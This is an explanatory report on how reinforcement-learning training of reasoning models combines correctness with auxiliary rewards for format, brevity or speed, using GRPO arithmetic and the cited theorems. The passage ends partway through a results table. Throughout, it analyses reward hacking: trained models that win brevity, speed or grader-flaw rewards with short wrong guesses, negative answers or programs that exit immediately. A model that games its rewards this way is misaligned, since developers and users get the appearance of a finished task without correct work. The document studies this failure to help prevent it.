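# Combining auxiliary rewards with correctness in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

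## How a reasoning model is trained on several rewards at once

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before it gives a final answer. Developers train a network to predict text, fine-tune it on example responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model attempts problems, each attempt gets a score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. In mathematics and programming, the main score records whether the answer is right. Developers increasingly add smaller scores for other properties, such as a required format, a short response or a program that runs fast. The standard training algorithms use a single number per attempt, so developers must choose a formula, called the composition rule, to combine the separate scores. A badly chosen rule can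 produce a model that writes short, correctly formatted answers that are wrong.

### Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning for chat assistants usually takes its scores from a reward model, a separate neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Reasoning models mostly get their scores from a program, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit the model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) lists the typical programs as unit tests, exact-match checks, and scores for how much an answer overlaps with the reference.

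Such a program is called a verifier. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), the verifier for mathematics finds the last boxed expression in the response, normalises the notation, and returns 1 if the result is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. The paper's maze verifier replays the model's moves and returns 1 only if they reach the goal without crossing a wall. A verifier for code runs the model's code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Gupta and Joshi also count language models that judge a response against a reference as verifiers, though most of the work on combining rewards uses the simpler kinds.

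The verifier's result is the correctness reward, C. It records whether a response passed the check, and a response can pass without being correct. In programming, for example, passing the public unit tests is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct (*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

Language models choose each token (a word or a fragment of one) partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different response each time, and training uses this variation. In an example from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), a model attempts one maths problem eight times. The verifier marks all eight attempts, and the optimiser makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the attempts are all correct or all wrong, the group contributes nothing, because there is either no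 failure to move away from or no success to reinforce. From the measured solve rates of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

### The GRPO advantage

Most of the experiments on combined rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model under training. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network of comparable size to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt, so that the optimiser can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group instead. For response i in a group of G responses to the same prompt:

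advantage(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r(i) is the single reward of response i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards. This operation is called group normalisation. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, and the optimiser raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. The full algorithm has two more terms that limit how far the policy can move, but they do not affect how rewards combine. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal, so every response in that group gets an advantage of zero.

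Take eight responses, three of them correct, with correctness as the only reward.

- The mean is 3/8 = 0.375.
- The standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8 = 0.484.
- Each correct response gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29.
- Each wrong response gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group. Each advantage measures only how much better or worse a response scored than the others in its group.

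Published figures can look inconsistent because of differences in how the standard deviation is computed. The calculation above divides by G inside the standard deviation, as Bay and Yearick do. Some software divides by G − 1, which gives +1.21 and −0.72 for this group. This shrinks every value in the group by the same factor and changes no signs.

Multiplying all eight rewards by ten, or adding five to each, does not change the advantages. GRPO's advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards within the group, so small weights on auxiliary rewards are less safe than they look.

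A common variant, Dr.GRPO, leaves out the division:

advantage(i) = r(i) − mean(r)

Without the division, correct responses in the group above get +0.625 and wrong ones −0.375. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed dropping the division because it gives more weight to prompts that are very hard or very easy. If only one of the eight responses is correct, the standard deviation falls to 0.331, and the correct response gets +2.65 under GRPO but +0.875 under Dr.GRPO. The division triples the advantage on this hard prompt, compared with roughly doubling it on the easier one.

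Dr.GRPO also removes GRPO's division of each response's contribution by its length. With that division, each token is penalized less in a long wrong response than in a short wrong one, and reinforced more in a short correct response than in a long correct one. Liu and Chen's team argue that this bias explains part of the growth in response length that others had interpreted as a sign of deeper reasoning. The bias matters for any experiment with a brevity reward, because GRPO already influences response length without one.

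### What developers reward besides correctness

An auxiliary reward, A for short, is any further reward for a property other than being right. Four kinds come up repeatedly.

**Format.** Software often has to find the answer or a tool call inside the model's text. In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small models to call tools and required them to put the reasoning, the tool call and the final answer each in its own pair of tags. The format reward is 1 if all the required fields appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. Before training, one of the models, with about 1.5 billion parameters, got the format right on only 4.74% of test cases.

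**Length.** Reasoning models tend to write long chains of reasoning even for trivial questions, which uses more computation and keeps the user waiting. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that the extra length doesn't consistently improve accuracy. The NVIDIA team's length reward is 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that limit on 91.5% of its responses to problems from AIME, a hard school math competition.

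**Speed.** One correct program can take far longer to run than another. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave an auxiliary reward of 1 when a program's slowest test used less than 60 milliseconds of processor time. To make sure that speed depended on the solution method, they added a large input to every problem and kept only the problems where the human reference solution needed at least 10 milliseconds on that input.

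**Running without errors.** The NVIDIA team give a reward of 1 to code that compiles and runs without crashing, alongside a correctness reward equal to the share of tests passed. On one of their four coding benchmarks, 48.9% of the starting model's programs failed to compile or crashed. Any program that passes every test also earns the reward for running without errors, so that reward mainly separates failing programs from one another.

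All of these auxiliary rewards take little compute to check, and a wrong response can earn any of them. For example, a guess is short, and a program that exits immediately is fast and never crashes. The correctness reward is usually harder to earn, and how much harder varies from prompt to prompt.

### The four outcomes of a response

When C and A are both 1 or 0, a response can have one of four outcomes: joint success, correct-only, auxiliary-only, or neither. Li and Woo's team print real outputs that show the first three. The question asks for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, which is 4, and the auxiliary reward goes to responses under 200 tokens. A model trained on correctness alone works through the problem and gets 4, but uses 205 tokens, so its response is correct-only. A model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards replies with a bare 8-token template and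 the answer 1, which is auxiliary-only. A third model, trained under a rule that ties the brevity reward to correctness, gets 4 within the limit, which is joint success. A long response with a wrong answer would be neither.

A composition rule assigns a number to each of these outcomes. Three simple rules do it as follows.

| Outcome | C | A | C + A | C(1 + A)/2 | C × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
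| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary-only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct-only | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Joint success | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest way to add the correctness reward C and the auxiliary reward A is C + A. The general form is C + wA, where w is the weight on the auxiliary reward. The model gets the auxiliary reward whether or not its answer is right. In *GDPO*, Liu and Dong's team describe summing all the rewards and passing the total to GRPO as the usual practice. If A rewards short answers, equal weights give a short wrong answer the same total as a long right one. With w = 0.1, the short wrong answer would get 0.1 and the long right one would still get 1.

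C(1 + A)/2 is a gated composition. It adds the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct, and still gives some reward for a correct answer that misses the auxiliary target. It is the rule that Li and colleagues use, C(1 + λA)/(1 + λ), with the bonus size λ set to 1. Dividing by 2 only keeps the maximum at 1. Because the overall scale of the reward does not affect GRPO, C(1 + A) would train the model identically.

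The strict product, C × A, multiplies the correctness reward C by the auxiliary reward A. It rewards an answer only if it is correct and meets the auxiliary target, so a correct answer that misses the target gets no reward. When both rewards are either 0 or 1, the product equals the smaller of the two.

Rewards in practice don't always fit the four rows. For example, the tool-calling correctness reward in *GDPO* ranges from −3 to 3, and a reward based on the share of tests passed can take any value between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is simplest for binary rewards, and the main proofs cover that case.

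The choice of rule reaches the model only through the advantages, so it helps to put the earlier group of eight through each column. Three responses are still correct. Now suppose that one of those is also short, and that two of the five wrong responses are short. The GRPO advantages are:

| Outcome | Responses in the group | C alone | C + A | C(1 + A)/2 | C × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | −0.77 | −1.13 | −0.71 | −0.38 |
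| Auxiliary-only | 2 | −0.77 | +0.38 | −0.71 | −0.38 |
| Correct-only | 2 | +1.29 | +0.38 | +0.71 | −0.38 |
| Joint success | 1 | +1.29 | +1.89 | +2.12 | +2.65 |

Training on the sum gives the two short wrong answers the same positive advantage as the two long correct ones, so both kinds become more likely. The gated rule gives all five wrong answers the same negative advantage and all three correct ones a positive advantage, which is largest for the short one. The strict product gives the two long correct answers the same negative advantage as the wrong ones, so they become less likely. Dr.GRPO would change the sizes of the advantages but not their signs or which ones are equal, and the values in the sum's column would be −0.75, +0.25, +0.25 and +1.25.

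## What it means for correctness to stay dominant

Developers who add a brevity or speed reward usually want correctness to remain the main goal. That wish can mean three different things:

- **Response ranking:** every correct response gets a higher combined reward than every wrong one.
- **Best policy:** the policy with the highest average combined reward is also the most accurate policy available.
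- **Training outcome:** the training algorithm actually arrives at that policy.

Response ranking is the easiest to check because it depends only on the rewards for the four outcomes. Under C + wA with binary rewards, a correct response gets at least 1 and a wrong one at most w, so every correct response ranks above every wrong one when w is below 1. The gated rule also ranks them this way. The strict product does not, because a correct response that earns no auxiliary reward gets 0, the same as a wrong response.

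A rule can pass this check and still make an inaccurate policy the best one, because reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over many sampled responses, and a model can't always produce a correct one. Suppose that w is 0.2, that the model solves a certain prompt on 10% of its long attempts, and that no short response to it is correct. A correct response gets 1 and a short guess gets 0.2. But long attempts earn only 0.1 on average, so the best policy is to always guess, which gives an accuracy of zero on this prompt.

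A mixture of guesses and attempts does no better. If the model guesses on a fraction q of its responses, its average reward is 0.1 + 0.1q and its accuracy is 10% × (1 − q). Every step towards guessing raises the reward and lowers the accuracy. On this kind of prompt, guessing is the better policy whenever the solve rate is below 20%, which is the weight itself. The same arithmetic covers any two policies. If one is more accurate by Δp and the other earns the auxiliary reward more often by Δa, the more accurate one scores higher under C + wA only when

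Δp > w × Δa

Prompt difficulty affects this condition through Δp but doesn't affect the response ranking, so a weight that looks safe in a table of outcomes can fail on hard prompts.

Giving correctness the largest weight may not make the model prioritize it during training. Liu and colleagues report that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights the developer assigned.

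### Hackable rewards

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward that the algorithm sees while performance on the real goal gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the idea. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders by average reward. In practice, one function is the reward used in training, and the other is the true reward, the standard by which the developer would judge the model.

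One of their examples is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the training reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the second. This reversal makes the pair of rewards hackable. If the training reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders.

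Language models choose their responses partly at random, and for such policies nearly every pair of training reward and true reward is hackable. For example, let the training reward be C + 0.2A, where A is 1 for short responses and 0 for long ones, and let the true reward be C. A policy that is always correct and long averages a training reward of 1. A policy that is correct and short on 90% of its responses and wrong and long on the rest averages 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, despite its lower accuracy. The second policy gets the higher training reward as long as it is wrong on fewer than one response in six. The gated reward C(1 + 0.2A) is hackable too, because neither policy ever gives a short wrong answer, so both average the same as before.

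Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove a general version: over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof is short when a policy can mix whole responses freely. Suppose neither reward is constant and they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then one policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. For any third policy, some random mixture of the best and worst policies matches its score under the first reward, and some mixture matches its score under the second. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores above the third policy on one reward and below it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every third policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

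Hackability is a poor test for choosing a composition rule because, by the theorem, practically every useful rule fails it. Skalse, Howe and their colleagues note that a hackable pair is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. In the example with 1.08, a model that could always give short, correct answers would earn 1.2, the highest possible reward, with perfect accuracy.

Li and colleagues therefore define multi-reward hacking using only the policies that maximise the combined reward. The combined reward exhibits hacking if, for each of these policies, another policy has a strictly lower combined reward and a strictly higher true reward. The prompt with a 10% solve rate meets this definition when the true reward is correctness, because always guessing is the only policy that maximises the combined reward, and attempting the problem has a lower combined reward and a higher accuracy.

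The failure in that example would occur even if the answer check were perfect and the token count exact, because it comes from adding the two rewards. That's why Li and colleagues call hacking a property of the combined reward and not of any single one. Both comparisons in the definition are strict, so ties don't count. If two policies share the highest combined reward and only one is accurate, the definition isn't met, even though training could settle on the inaccurate one.

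### The two-reward model

To study the problem exactly, Li and colleagues reduce it to one prompt, two binary rewards and three actions, each standing for a whole way of responding. The null action earns neither reward. The auxiliary-favouring action, such as a short guess, always earns the auxiliary reward and is sometimes correct by luck. The primary-favouring action is a genuine attempt at the problem.

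The probabilities depend on two numbers. Compatibility, η, is the chance that one response satisfies both rewards. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that a genuine attempt is correct when joint success does not occur.

| Action | Joint success | Correct-only | Auxiliary-only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Short guess | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Genuine attempt | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

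In one illustration, Li and colleagues set ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. A guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time. A genuine attempt is correct and short 10% of the time, correct but long 81% of the time, and wrong and long 9% of the time, which gives it an overall accuracy of 91%.

Under the plain sum C + A, the guess earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the attempt earns 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01. The guess earns 0.09 more, although it is 81 percentage points less accurate. In general, the guess leads by (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive unless the attempt always succeeds or the two rewards always occur together. With a weight w on the auxiliary reward, the guess wins whenever η is below w. The earlier prompt with a 10% solve rate has η = 0, ρ = 0.1 and w = 0.2. Li and colleagues also prove that, for the plain sum, an idealised form of GRPO converges to the guess from any starting policy.

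In this simplified model, the guess and the attempt have the same chance of joint success, and there is no action between them, such as a genuine attempt with the unnecessary steps removed. Real reasoning models have many such options, and training with a brevity reward is supposed to find them.

### Correctness first, brevity as a tie-breaker

The strictest reading of "correctness first" is lexicographic priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines this as maximising the expected value of the first reward, then maximising the second among only the policies that achieve that maximum. The paper builds on an algorithm that Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published in 1998. If the first reward is for correctness and the second is for brevity, a policy that is correct 90.0% of the time and always gives long answers ranks above one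 that is correct 89.9% of the time and always gives short ones.

No finite weight can reproduce this ranking. With w = 0.2, the 89.9% policy scores 1.099 and the 90.0% policy scores 0.900. A weight below 0.001 would rank these two correctly, but it would fail for two policies whose accuracies differ by less than the weight. The condition Δp > w × Δa must hold for every possible Δp, and a randomised policy's accuracy can change by an arbitrarily small amount.

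Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the difficulty to an assumption called continuity. The average of a single number can express only preferences that satisfy it. If a short correct answer is better than a long correct one, which is better than a wrong one, continuity requires some gamble between the short correct answer and the wrong one to be exactly as good as the long correct answer. With w = 0.2, that gamble has a one-in-six chance of being wrong, since 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. For a developer who puts correctness strictly first, no such gamble exists, because any chance of a wrong answer makes the gamble worse than the long correct answer, and with no chance of one it is better. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity need a list of numbers, compared in order.

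There is an exception when accuracy can change only in steps. If a model gives one fixed answer to each of 500 problems, any change in its accuracy is at least 0.002, so any positive weight on the auxiliary reward below 0.002 gives the lexicographic order exactly. This fits another theorem by Skalse and Howe's team, which guarantees that unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates that theorem with a corrected condition on the policies. The exception is little help in training, because the policy is random and group normalisation can magnify a tiny weight.

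One family of algorithms from Skalse, Hammond and their colleagues trains on the first reward, records the level reached, and then trains on the second under the constraint that the first may not fall more than a small tolerance below that level. If it falls further, a multiplier on the first reward grows until the policy recovers. Each update uses a weighted sum of the two rewards, but the weights change during training to protect the first.

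They tested these algorithms on simulated control tasks, and in one of them training failed to enforce the strict priority. The task was a traffic junction where the first priority was to avoid collisions and the second was to reach the destination. Avoiding collisions was too hard, and all the algorithms they compared collided about as often as an agent acting at random. They still became better at reaching the destination. A reasoning model trained with strict priorities would have the same problem on a prompt it cannot solve at all. Every policy has zero accuracy on that prompt, so a second priority of brevity would favour the shortest wrong answer.

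Some papers also use "lexicographic" for rewards that don't have this property. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to write research ideas, scores each idea on five primary and four secondary checklist items. If the idea meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the number it meets out of all nine. An idea that meets all five primary items gets 5, while one that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones gets 7, so the reward fails even the response ranking.

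### Why a bonus on the final answer is not neutral

Some extra rewards do leave the best policy alone, whatever their size. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Their construction gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional

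F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For any choice of potential, the best policies stay the same. They also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the original reward, an addition that lacks this form can change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to additions of that kind.

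For a language model, the starting state s₀ is the prompt, each later state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the final state s_T is the finished response. GRPO scores the whole response with one undiscounted number, so γ is 1. Over T tokens, the added terms are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. For tasks that end, the guarantee also requires the potential to be zero in every final state. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits the zero-potential condition to Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

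A brevity bonus is not potential-based shaping, because it adds 0.2 to a short response and 0 to a long response to the same prompt, while shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to both. Setting the potential of a finished short response to 0.2 and all other potentials to zero would reproduce the bonus exactly, but it would violate the condition that finished responses have zero potential, so the best policy would no longer be guaranteed to stay the same. On the prompt with a 10% solve rate, the bonus does change the best policy, from attempting the problem to guessing.

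Genuine potential-based shaping would have no effect at all on GRPO, because it adds the same amount to every response in a group.

According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way in 2015 to convert any extra reward into a potential that also depends on the action and the time, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the converted reward can still alter the best policy. They proposed shrinking the extra reward so that its influence is gone by the end of training.

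Under the theorem, a bonus can still be safe on some prompts. In the two-reward model with w = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, a genuine attempt stays the best policy. But the developer has no general guarantee, and must work out for each rule which prompts are safe.

### A user who would accept the trade

So far the true reward has been correctness alone. Many users would accept slightly lower accuracy for much shorter answers, and for them a model that makes this trade may be doing what they want. Li and colleagues compare two true rewards in their model, for a combined reward that treats C and A equally:

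| True reward | True reward lost by guessing | Hacking when |
|---|---|---|
| C | (1 − η)ρ | ρ > 0 |
| w_P·C + w_A·A, with w_P > w_A | (1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A) | ρw_P > w_A |

The second column follows from the outcome probabilities. Switching from the genuine attempt to the guess lowers accuracy by (1 − η)ρ and raises the rate of short answers by 1 − η. The switch therefore loses ρ points of accuracy for each point of brevity gained, and the user accepts a loss of at most w_A/w_P, which is 0.11 with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity. At ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the guess is worth 0.19 to this user and the attempt 0.83, so the switch is clearly hacking.

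A small loss of accuracy can be hacking too. Let η be 0.9 and ρ be 0.5. The genuine attempt is now correct 95% of the time and short 90% of the time, and the alternative is correct 90% of the time and always short. Switching to the alternative loses five points of accuracy and gains ten points of brevity, which is 0.5 points of accuracy lost per point of brevity gained. A user who weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 would give up at most 0.11, so for that user the switch is hacking. A user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give up as much as 0.67, so for that user the same trained model is an improvement.

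The conclusion also changes for the prompt with the 10% solve rate. For the user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a short guess is worth 0.1 and a long attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This user prefers a quick wrong answer to waiting for a long one that is wrong 90% of the time, so guessing on this prompt is not reward hacking.

If a developer knows how much correctness the user would give up for a unit of A, here 0.11, the natural choice is to set w to that value in C + wA. The best policy is then the one the user wants on every prompt in the model, although GRPO may still not find it. With w = 0.2, the best policy is hacking on prompts where ρ lies between 0.11 and 0.2. With w below 0.11, the best policy on some prompts is a long attempt where the user would prefer a short guess. The definition of multi-reward hacking, read literally, covers that case too.

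## Weighted sums and why small weights can fail

A small auxiliary weight does not always keep correctness first. Guessing can still have the higher average reward, as it did for the prompt with a 10% solve rate. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can make a weight of 0.001 train the model as strongly as a weight of 1.

### When guessing has the higher average reward

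In the two-reward model, a short guess earns η + w on average, and a genuine attempt earns η(1 + w) + (1 − η)ρ. The difference is

guess − attempt = (1 − η)(w − ρ)

The guess has the higher average exactly when w is greater than ρ. Compatibility, η, affects the size of the gap but not its sign.

Dr.GRPO, the variant without the division, has the same threshold. Li and colleagues show that in their model its expected update is the exact gradient of the average reward multiplied by (n − 1)/n, where n is the group size. They cite a 2020 theorem by Mei and colleagues, which states that training on the exact gradient finds the action with the highest average reward from any starting policy that gives each action some probability. So Dr.GRPO, on average, learns to attempt the problem when w is below ρ and to guess when w is above it. A developer who uses it needs a weight below the lowest ρ in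 the training set, excluding prompts with ρ = 0, where an attempt is no more accurate than a guess.

### How group normalisation cancels the weight

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes the threshold. Suppose the model answers a hard prompt eight times, always incorrectly, and three of the answers are short. Those three get a reward of w, and the other five get 0.

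- The mean is 3w/8 = 0.375w.
- The standard deviation is w × √(3 × 5)/8 = 0.484w.
- Each short answer gets (w − 0.375w)/0.484w = +1.29.
- Each of the others gets (0 − 0.375w)/0.484w = −0.77.

The weight appears in every term and cancels, so the advantages are the same whether w is 1 or 0.001. They also equal the advantages from the earlier group with three correct answers and no auxiliary reward, so GRPO reinforces the three short wrong answers here as strongly as it would reinforce three correct ones. The constant that implementations add to the denominator would matter only if the weight were about as small as that constant.

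Li and colleagues give the general formula for a group of n responses in which K earn the higher of two rewards. Each of those K gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K), and each of the others gets −√(K/(n − K)). If only one of eight wrong answers is short, its advantage is √7 ≈ 2.65, so the rarer the shortcut, the harder GRPO pushes the model towards it.

A correct answer in the group changes this. The table compares the group above with one in which one of the long attempts succeeds.

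| Group | Responses | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correct answer | 3 short guesses | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| No correct answer | 5 failed attempts | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| One correct answer | 1 successful attempt | +1.00 | +2.62 | +2.65 |
| One correct answer | 3 short guesses | +1.00 | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| One correct answer | 4 failed attempts | −1.00 | −0.51 | −0.38 |

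When the group contains a correct answer, a small weight works as the developer intended, and the short guesses get a negative advantage. Together, the two groups contain ten attempts, one of which succeeded, and six guesses, none of which did. With w = 0.001, the average reward was 0.1 for attempts, a hundred times the 0.001 for guesses. But the average advantage across both groups is −0.27 for attempts and +0.46 for guesses, so GRPO moves the model towards guessing. Under Dr.GRPO, the same sixteen responses give an average advantage of +0.04 for attempts and −0.06 for guesses.

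How much damage this does depends on how often a group has no correct answer. If all eight responses are attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, 43% of groups have no correct answer. With a 50% chance, 0.4% do. The share also rises as the model guesses more, because guesses replace attempts that might have succeeded. If the chance of success is 50% but only one response in ten is an attempt, 66% of groups have no correct answer.

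### A theorem about equal weights

The result that the plain sum leads to guessing from any starting policy is Li and colleagues' Theorem 1. It has these assumptions:

- The composition rule is symmetric, which means that swapping the two rewards doesn't change the total. C + A and the larger of C and A are both symmetric, while 0.9C + 0.1A is not.
- Earning either reward gives more than earning neither, and earning both gives at least as much as earning one. This excludes the strict product, which gives nothing for a single reward.
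- η and ρ are both below 1, so the two rewards don't always occur together and an attempt can fail.
- Each group has at least two responses. The step size can be any positive number.
- Training follows the expected GRPO update, averaged over all the groups that the model could have sampled.

Under these assumptions, the probability of the guess tends to 1. The policy in the model has one adjustable number for each of the three actions, and raising an action's number makes that action more likely. The expected change in an action's number is the step size times the action's probability times the average advantage of responses that take it.

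1. If the other rewards in a group stay fixed, a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises. Let S be the sum of the other rewards and Q the sum of their squares. For a response with reward r, define d = (n − 1)r − S and V = (n − 1)Q − S². Its advantage is then √(n − 1) × d/√(d² + nV), which increases with d and therefore with r.
2. A guess never does worse than an attempt with the same luck. Both have joint success with probability η and then earn the same amount. Otherwise the guess earns the reward for a single success, while the attempt earns that reward with probability ρ and nothing extra with probability 1 − ρ. By the first step, a guess has a higher average advantage than an attempt, and an attempt does at least as well as the null response.
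3. The advantages in every group add up to zero, so the three averages, weighted by the probabilities of the actions, also add up to zero. The highest of them, for the guess, must be positive, and the lowest, for the null response, must be negative.
4. The odds of a guess against a null response therefore rise at every update. Li and colleagues show that these odds can't level off, so the null response disappears.
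5. With only guesses and attempts left, the average advantage is positive for guesses and negative for attempts. The model shifts towards guessing until attempts disappear too.

Accuracy can rise for a long time before it falls. An action's update is proportional to its probability, so a model that often attempts the problem and rarely guesses may at first learn to attempt it even more. In one example, Li and colleagues start with 50% null responses, 5% guesses and 45% attempts, with ρ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1. The share of attempts grows at first, and then guesses take over, reaching 99% after 10,235 updates. In another example, which starts with 80% null responses, 1% guesses and 19% attempts, with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, the same takeover requires a million updates. The theorem describes where training eventually ends up, and a real run may stop well before that.

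The theorem depends on the assumption that ρ is below 1. If attempts always succeed, the sum gives a guess and an attempt the same rewards, and the model settles on whichever it does more often at the start. At ρ = 0.99 the theorem holds, but the difference in average reward is at most 0.01, so training pushes the model only weakly towards guessing.

The proof also works for Dr.GRPO and exact policy gradients. It doesn't cover unequal weights or account for how training a language model on one prompt affects its behaviour on others.

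### The largest safe weight

For unequal weights, Li and colleagues computed the expected updates numerically by listing every possible group of eight responses and weighting each by its probability. They then searched for the largest weight at which the model still learns to attempt the problem. The results are observations about this small model, and no theorem guarantees them.

The table gives the largest safe w in C + wA. The Dr.GRPO column gives the exact threshold from the average reward. The middle two columns are for GRPO when no response can be both correct and short (η = 0). The "mostly attempts" start has 85% attempts, 5% guesses and 10% null responses, and the "mostly guesses" start has 10% attempts, 60% guesses and 30% null responses. The last column is for η = 0.1, starting from 45% attempts and 5% guesses.

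| ρ | Dr.GRPO | GRPO, mostly attempts | GRPO, mostly guesses | GRPO, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | about 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | about 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | about 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | about 0.3 |

A value of 1 means that every weight below 1 was safe. A value of 0 means that the model learned to guess with every weight tested, down to 0.001.

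On easy prompts, GRPO is safer than Dr.GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a small difference in favour of correctness. Suppose seven responses are correct and long, one is a short wrong guess, and w is 0.9. The guess's reward is only 0.1 lower than the others, but its advantage under GRPO is −2.65. In these calculations, any weight below 1 was safe once ρ reached 0.75.

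On hard prompts, the division has the opposite effect. When ρ was 0.2 or lower, the model learned to guess at every tested weight, even when it started with 85% attempts. When it started with mostly guesses, this happened even at ρ = 0.45. A training set usually contains prompts of many difficulties, so a single weight must be safe for the hardest ones, and no tested weight was safe for them with GRPO.

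The last column uses a looser test. A weight passes if the final policy's value is within 0.01 of the value of attempting the problem, for a user who weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. The column's values stay close to ρ, even at ρ = 0.3. But at ρ = 0.3 and w = 0.2, the outcome still depended on the start, with the model learning to attempt the problem from the 45% start and to guess from the 10% start.

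### Training language models with four auxiliary rewards

Li and colleagues then trained real models, mainly two from the Qwen3 family with about 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Correctness is always one of the two rewards. The other is one of these four:

- In mathematics, 1 for a response under 200 tokens. Some correct responses are this short.
- In mathematics, 1 for a negative final answer. The correct answer is negative on only about 5% of the problems, so the reward imitates a flaw in a grader.
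- In programming, the 60-millisecond speed reward described earlier. Some correct programs are this fast.
- In programming, 1 for a program that finishes in under 3 milliseconds. No correct program in the test set is this fast, and the easiest way to earn the reward is to exit at once.

The mathematics problems come from the hard part of the Big-Math dataset, and the programming problems from a filtered version of DeepCoder with 3,741 training problems. Each run lasted 500 steps with groups of eight responses. Responses were limited to 512 tokens in mathematics and 4,096 in programming. Li and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,498 mathematics and 185 programming problems kept out of training. Their main measure is pass@4, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of four tries.

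The table gives pass@4 for the models before training and after training on correctness alone, an equal-weight sum, or 0.9C + 0.1A. Li and colleagues tested the 0.9/0.1 sum only in mathematics.

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Untrained | Correctness only | Equal weights | 0.9 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
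| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
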